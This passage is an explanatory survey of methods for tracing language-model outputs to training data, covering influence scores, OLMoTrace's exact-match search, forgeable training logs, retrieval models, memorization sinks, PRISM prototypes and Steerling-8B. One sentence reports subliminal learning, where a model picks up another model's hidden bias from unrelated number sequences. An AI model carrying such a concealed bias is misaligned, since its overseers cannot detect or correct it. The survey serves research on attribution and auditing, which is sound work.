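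In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC named only the subject or only the answer, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because normalisation gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A sentence that names only one of the two may still have affected the output by making the answer more familiar to the model, and the retraining experiment often removed such sentences too. The low percentages for facts therefore show that the scores often miss sentences that state the fact, but they don't show that the top-ranked sentences had no effect. Each setting was trained only once, so randomness could explain some of the differences.

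Researchers can also estimate influence in reverse, by training the model on the output and seeing which documents the change affects. This works because the influence formula gives the same number when the document and the query are swapped. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model for ten steps to make a generated text more likely and, separately, for ten steps to make it less likely. They then rank training samples by the difference in loss between the two models. This takes less computation because it requires each training sample's loss but not its gradient.

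The method was tested by retraining a small language model on literary texts and measuring its loss on four generated sentences. Removing the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked training samples raised the loss on those sentences more than removing the samples chosen by TrackStar, BM25 or Gecko. Four sentences are too few to establish a general advantage. The training samples also overlapped by half, so much of a removed sample's text may have remained in neighbouring samples, which would make the effect of removing it look smaller.

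Together, the retraining experiments support using influence scores to choose fairly large groups of samples that affect a widespread pattern, such as copying or a grammatical rule. The scores are much less reliable for finding the sentences that taught a model a particular fact. Normalised scores also don't predict the size of an effect, and even unnormalised scores can't simply be added up for documents that repeat each other.

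None of these experiments removed a single document from a large model's training data. The effect of one page would probably be hard to separate from the randomness of training, even with several runs. A high influence score is therefore a good reason to examine a page, but it doesn't establish that the model would have answered differently without that page. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on the scores could lead to unfair payments to authors, or to blaming the wrong data for a model's behaviour.

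## Finding matching text and keeping a record of sources

Influence scores take a lot of computation and often miss the sentences that state a fact. Another way to look for sources is to search the training text for the words the model produced, which takes much less computation. The search doesn't use the model's weights, so it works for any model whose training text is available.

### How OLMoTrace searches the training text

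*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the OLMo models, whose training data is published by their developer, the Allen Institute for AI. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

Reading the whole corpus for every query would take too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, and the index lists the positions of all suffixes in sorted order. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted suffixes begin with "cat", "mat", "on", "sat", "the cat" and "the mat", so both occurrences of "the" are next to each other. A search that halves the list at each step needs only about 40 steps in a corpus of this size.

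OLMoTrace then processes a response in five steps:

1. **Find the longest matches.** From each position in the response, the tool looks up all the text that follows. The corpus rarely contains that exact text, but the search ends where it would belong in the sorted list, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it. In the small example, "the cat ran away" belongs just before "the cat sat on the mat", so the longest match is "the cat". A match can't run past a full stop or line break, or begin or end inside a word. The tool drops matches that are part of longer ones.
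2. **Filter out common phrases.** The tool multiplies the frequencies of a match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give $10^{-8}$, while three that each make up 0.01% give $10^{-12}$, so the shorter but rarer phrase ranks higher. The number of matches kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
3. **Retrieve documents.** The tool fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
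4. **Merge duplicates.** It joins overlapping matches and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. **Rank and display.** BM25, the word-based search formula from the previous section, compares each document with the prompt and response. The tool lists the documents in that order and highlights the matches in three shades.

The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations with an average response of 458 tokens. The server needs 40 terabytes of fast disk storage but no graphics processors. Disk speed is the main limit, because each token in the response requires about 960 reads.

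Liu and colleagues also had a human expert rate the relevance of documents from an early version of the tool on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. For the same version, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.73 and 1.28. For the final version, they averaged 1.82 and 1.50, and 63% of the top documents scored at least 2. These ratings measure whether a document is about the right topic, not whether it affected the response. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence that the response is true.

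The tool is still useful for checking where a phrase occurs. In one example, OLMo generated the statement that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the user could open a training document with the same words and judge whether that document was reliable. In another, a calculation in the model's solution to a competition problem appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

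### Why a match is not a cause

A training document can match a model's output without having caused it. Suppose a model writes "Angela Merkel was born in Hamburg", and the same sentence occurs in thousands of training documents. OLMoTrace would show ten of them at random, but removing any one from the training data would almost certainly leave the answer unchanged, because so many copies would remain.

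A page can also teach a model a fact without sharing a long phrase with the model's answer. It might say that the future chancellor "came into the world in a Hamburg hospital", or give her birthplace in German. The training data behind an answer may even be about a different subject. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picked up another model's hidden bias from seemingly unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers.

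Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On excerpts of more than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank (100% if the true source always comes first) was 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method's. These experiments were preliminary, but the result follows directly from how exact matching works, since each new name splits a long match into short pieces that many programs share.

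Searching by meaning can find paraphrases, but *DataDignity* (2026) warns that text retrieval can favor similar text over text that supports the answer. It adds a method that averages the model's hidden vectors as the model reads a candidate document, then measures how closely this average points towards the answer's tokens. This may show which documents would lead the model to the answer. But the model can also read documents that were never in its training data, so a high score doesn't show that the document was a source.

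An output can also resemble a work that was absent from the training data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an image model that produced recognisable pictures of SpongeBob, although its training data, a carefully collected set of openly licensed images, reportedly contained no pictures of him. One may have been included by mistake, but if none was, the model must have assembled the character from other images and descriptions.

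### Why ordinary training loses the source

In each training step, the model processes a batch of $B$ documents and changes its weights by their average gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_b, \theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The weights keep only the result of the sum, and different documents can give the same result. In the earlier model with one weight and the loss $\frac12(\theta - x)^2$, suppose $\theta$ is currently 3. A batch with the numbers 1 and 6 has gradients of 2 and −3, which average −0.5. A batch with 3 and 4 has gradients of 0 and −1, which also average −0.5, so both batches give the same new weight. Complete training on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 also gives the same model as complete training on 2 and 4, because both data sets have a mean of 3.

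Researchers call two data sets forgeable if training on either can feasibly produce the same weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines this using a log of the training run and allows a small error at each step. To forge a log, someone replaces each batch from one data set with a batch from the other that causes almost the same update. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that if such replacements work in both directions without error, training on either data set can reach the same set of models. In that case, no one could tell from the weights alone which data set the developer used.

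Forging is much easier with one weight than with billions. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that batches suitable for forging are extremely unlikely to occur in realistic data, and that an auditor could use statistical tests to detect specially chosen batches. Forging therefore seems a limited practical threat to an audit with a full training log. But an auditor who has only the final weights can't run these tests, because they have no record of the batches.

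The influence of one document also depends on the rest of the training run. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Prototype Language Models* that influence estimates can change with data order and batch size. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, adding one person's details to the training data made the model memorise other people's details about 7.5 times as much. A complete record of sources would therefore have to include these interactions as well as the documents.

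Most outsiders lack the information that such a record would require:

- **The corpus.** Without it, they have nothing to search. If the weights are public, they can calculate the gradient of any document they suspect, but this doesn't reveal whether the document was in the training data.
- **The order of the data.** Without it, they can't repeat the run or tell what the model had already learned when it reached a document.
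- **The checkpoints.** These are copies of the weights saved during training. Without them, outsiders can't calculate the larger gradients that a document may have had before the model learned its contents.

An outsider can test whether a model recites a passage. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage exactly, the training data very probably contained a copy. When many websites carry the passage, the test doesn't show which copy the model learned from.

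### Models that read from an external store

One way to keep a record of sources is to leave some of the knowledge outside the weights. An early example is kNN-LM, from 2019, which adds a searchable store to a trained language model. For every position in a collection of text, the store holds the model's hidden vector as a key and the next token as its value. To continue a prompt, the system finds the keys closest to the prompt's vector and combines their tokens with the model's own prediction:

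$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{store}}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y)$$

Closer entries count for more, with a weight proportional to $e^{-d}$ at distance $d$. Suppose the Merkel prompt retrieves one entry at distance 1 with the token "German", and two at distance 2 with the tokens "German" and "Polish". Their weights before normalization are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so the probability of "German" based on the store alone is 0.79. If the model's own probability is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the final probability is $0.25 \times 0.79 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.65$. About 0.20 of this comes from the store, including 0.14 from the closest entry.

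Each entry can include the address of its source document. An experimenter can also delete an entry and repeat the prediction in moments to test the entry's effect directly. But the other 0.45 comes from the model's weights, where the sources remain unknown. The store also needs one entry for every token of text, and the system must search the store each time it generates a token.

RETRO, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, searches a large database for passages similar to the current part of the prompt. The model uses extra attention layers to take in information from those passages, instead of copying single tokens. This requires a different architecture and either training a new model or further training an existing one.

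Retrieval-augmented generation, now the more common approach, places the retrieved documents in the prompt. Liu and colleagues give Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews as examples. The software can record exactly which documents the model received, and prompt attribution can estimate how much each one affected the answer. The main drawbacks are the extra search and the longer prompt. OLMoTrace, which may look similar to users, finds documents only after the model has answered, so they can't have affected the answer through the prompt.

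A retrieved document isn't necessarily the source of the answer. If a page states that Merkel's mother tongue is German, the model may still have answered "German" from its weights. Running the prompt again without the page would test this with far less compute than retraining. A citation in the answer doesn't prove where the answer came from, since the model generates citations in the same way as other text. This also applies to a 2024 method that trains models to cite documents from their training data.

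### Setting neurons aside for memorised text

Training could also confine each document's influence to known weights. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) began by examining why removing memorised text from ordinary models often causes other damage. They trained a small model on 20,000 short children's stories, plus another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they added strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorised text and disabled them.

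Their more precise method worked well for removing the random strings but poorly for the natural stories. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the model uses many of the same features to reproduce memorized ordinary text and to predict new text. They proved that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that separates these two functions.

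Letting repeated stories change only a reserved set of neurons didn't solve the problem. The model learned less from the data, and disabling the reserved neurons still made its predictions worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them during training.

Memorization sinks use a less rigid division. In each feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons are shared, meaning they are active for every text, and the other 30% form a pool. Each text has an identifier that determines which pool neurons are active during training, so every repetition of the text activates the same ones. What the shared neurons learn about one text tends to fade as they train on others, but the pool neurons retain more because they are active for fewer texts. After training, the experimenters disable the whole pool.

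In the small model, this raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two-thirds of its value in a model that hadn't memorised them, while predictions of new stories remained about as good as with ordinary training. Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model with 360 million weights on 1 billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion weights on 2 billion tokens. In both models, disabling the pool closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

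The method is better at removing memorised text than at tracing it. There are far fewer pool neurons than texts, so each neuron is used for many texts and doesn't identify a single source. The pool also covers only feed-forward layers, so some of the memorised text that remains after removal may be in the attention weights, although it could also be in the shared feed-forward neurons.

Before training, the developer must also recognise repetitions of a text and give them the same identifier. The method tolerated wrong identifiers in 10% of repetitions but worked much less well when 50% were wrong. The web contains many edited copies of the same text, so assigning identifiers could be difficult. Ghosal and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a determined person could still extract the text.

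### Predictions from groups of training examples

A different approach makes the last step of a prediction easier to trace. Ley and colleagues, from Harvard and the company Guide Labs, built a model called PRISM that compares its final hidden vector $z$ with a set of learned vectors called prototypes. It keeps only the few most similar ones, and the logits are then an exact sum:

$$\text{logits} = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

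Here $W$ is the unembedding matrix, $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is its similarity to $z$, and $r$ is the part of $z$ that the prototypes leave out. If a prototype has a similarity of 0.8 and its vector gives "German" a score of 5, it adds 4 to the logit for "German". Training keeps each prototype close to the hidden vectors of training text, so a user can look up the passages whose vectors most resemble it.

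These models had up to 1.6 billion weights and were trained on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than that of comparable ordinary models, and sometimes higher. Ley and colleagues report that tracing predictions to training data was about 500 times faster than with gradient methods that use the same amount of memory.

But a prototype represents a group of similar contexts, not a single document. The passages near it show what kind of text activates it, but the model might have learned the same prototype without any one of them. The earlier layers are also ordinary transformer layers, so if they have already added "German" to the hidden vector, the prototypes can describe that information but can't show which document the model learned it from. The lookup tables that Jaiswal and colleagues made from feed-forward layers have a similar limit,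 because each entry belongs to one vocabulary token and combines what the model learned from all its training text.

### The claims for Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) presented a model with 8 billion weights as the first interpretable model that could trace any token it generates to its prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. The demonstration of tracing to training data showed how the concepts in a passage were distributed across broad sources such as ArXiv and Wikipedia, which is much less specific than naming a document.

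The company's August technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to search the training text for individual passages. The researchers divided the text into about 11 billion chunks, and a separate embedding model turned each chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers. To trace an output, the system averages Steerling's hidden vectors for the generated passage and uses a small network to convert the average into the embedding model's format. It then returns the chunks with the most similar vectors.

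The report calls this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". The search would also return similar chunks for a sentence that a person had written, even though those chunks didn't cause the person to write it. The search therefore provides the same kind of evidence as other searches by meaning, despite the model's unusual architecture.

Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 chunks already in the index and report that the correct chunk was among the top ten results in 96.8% of cases. This result shows that compressing each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 did little harm to the search. The test doesn't measure how often the system finds the source of an output.

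The trace to concepts is better supported because each logit is an exact sum of contributions from about 33,000 labelled concepts, many more unlabelled ones and a remainder. It still doesn't show where the model learned a concept. A forum post about the *Steerling-8B* announcement suggests, without testing the idea, that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The contributions do affect the logits by construction, but a label may not accurately describe what its concept does.

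The data index takes up 808 gigabytes, and Guide Labs also had to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts. The company reports that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. All these figures come from Guide Labs, and no independent test of the data traces seems to have appeared. One direct test would be to retrain a smaller version without the chunks the search returned, retrain it again without equally similar chunks the search ranked lower, and compare the effects.

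### What each kind of trace requires

The following table compares these approaches with the gradient and retraining methods from the previous section. "Checkpoints" means weights saved before the end of training.

| Method | Training corpus | Gradients | Checkpoints | Retraining | Changed architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model recites a passage | Only the passage | No | No | No | No |
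| Exact text matching, as in OLMoTrace | Yes, with an index | No | No | No | No |
| Search by meaning, as in Steerling-8B | Yes, as embeddings | No | No | No | No |
| Influence function on a finished model | Yes | Yes | No | Only to check the scores | No |
| Influence on a head's development | Yes, in training order | Yes | Yes | Only to check the scores | No |
| Removing documents and measuring the effect | Yes | No | Starting weights, for a close comparison | Yes | No |
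| Recording retrieved documents | Only the external store | No | No | No | Extra layers for RETRO, otherwise an added search system |
| Prototypes, as in PRISM | Yes, to find similar passages | Not to find similar passages | No | No | Yes, preferably from the start of training |
| Memorization sinks, for removal | Yes, with repeated texts identified | No | No | No | Yes, from the start of training |
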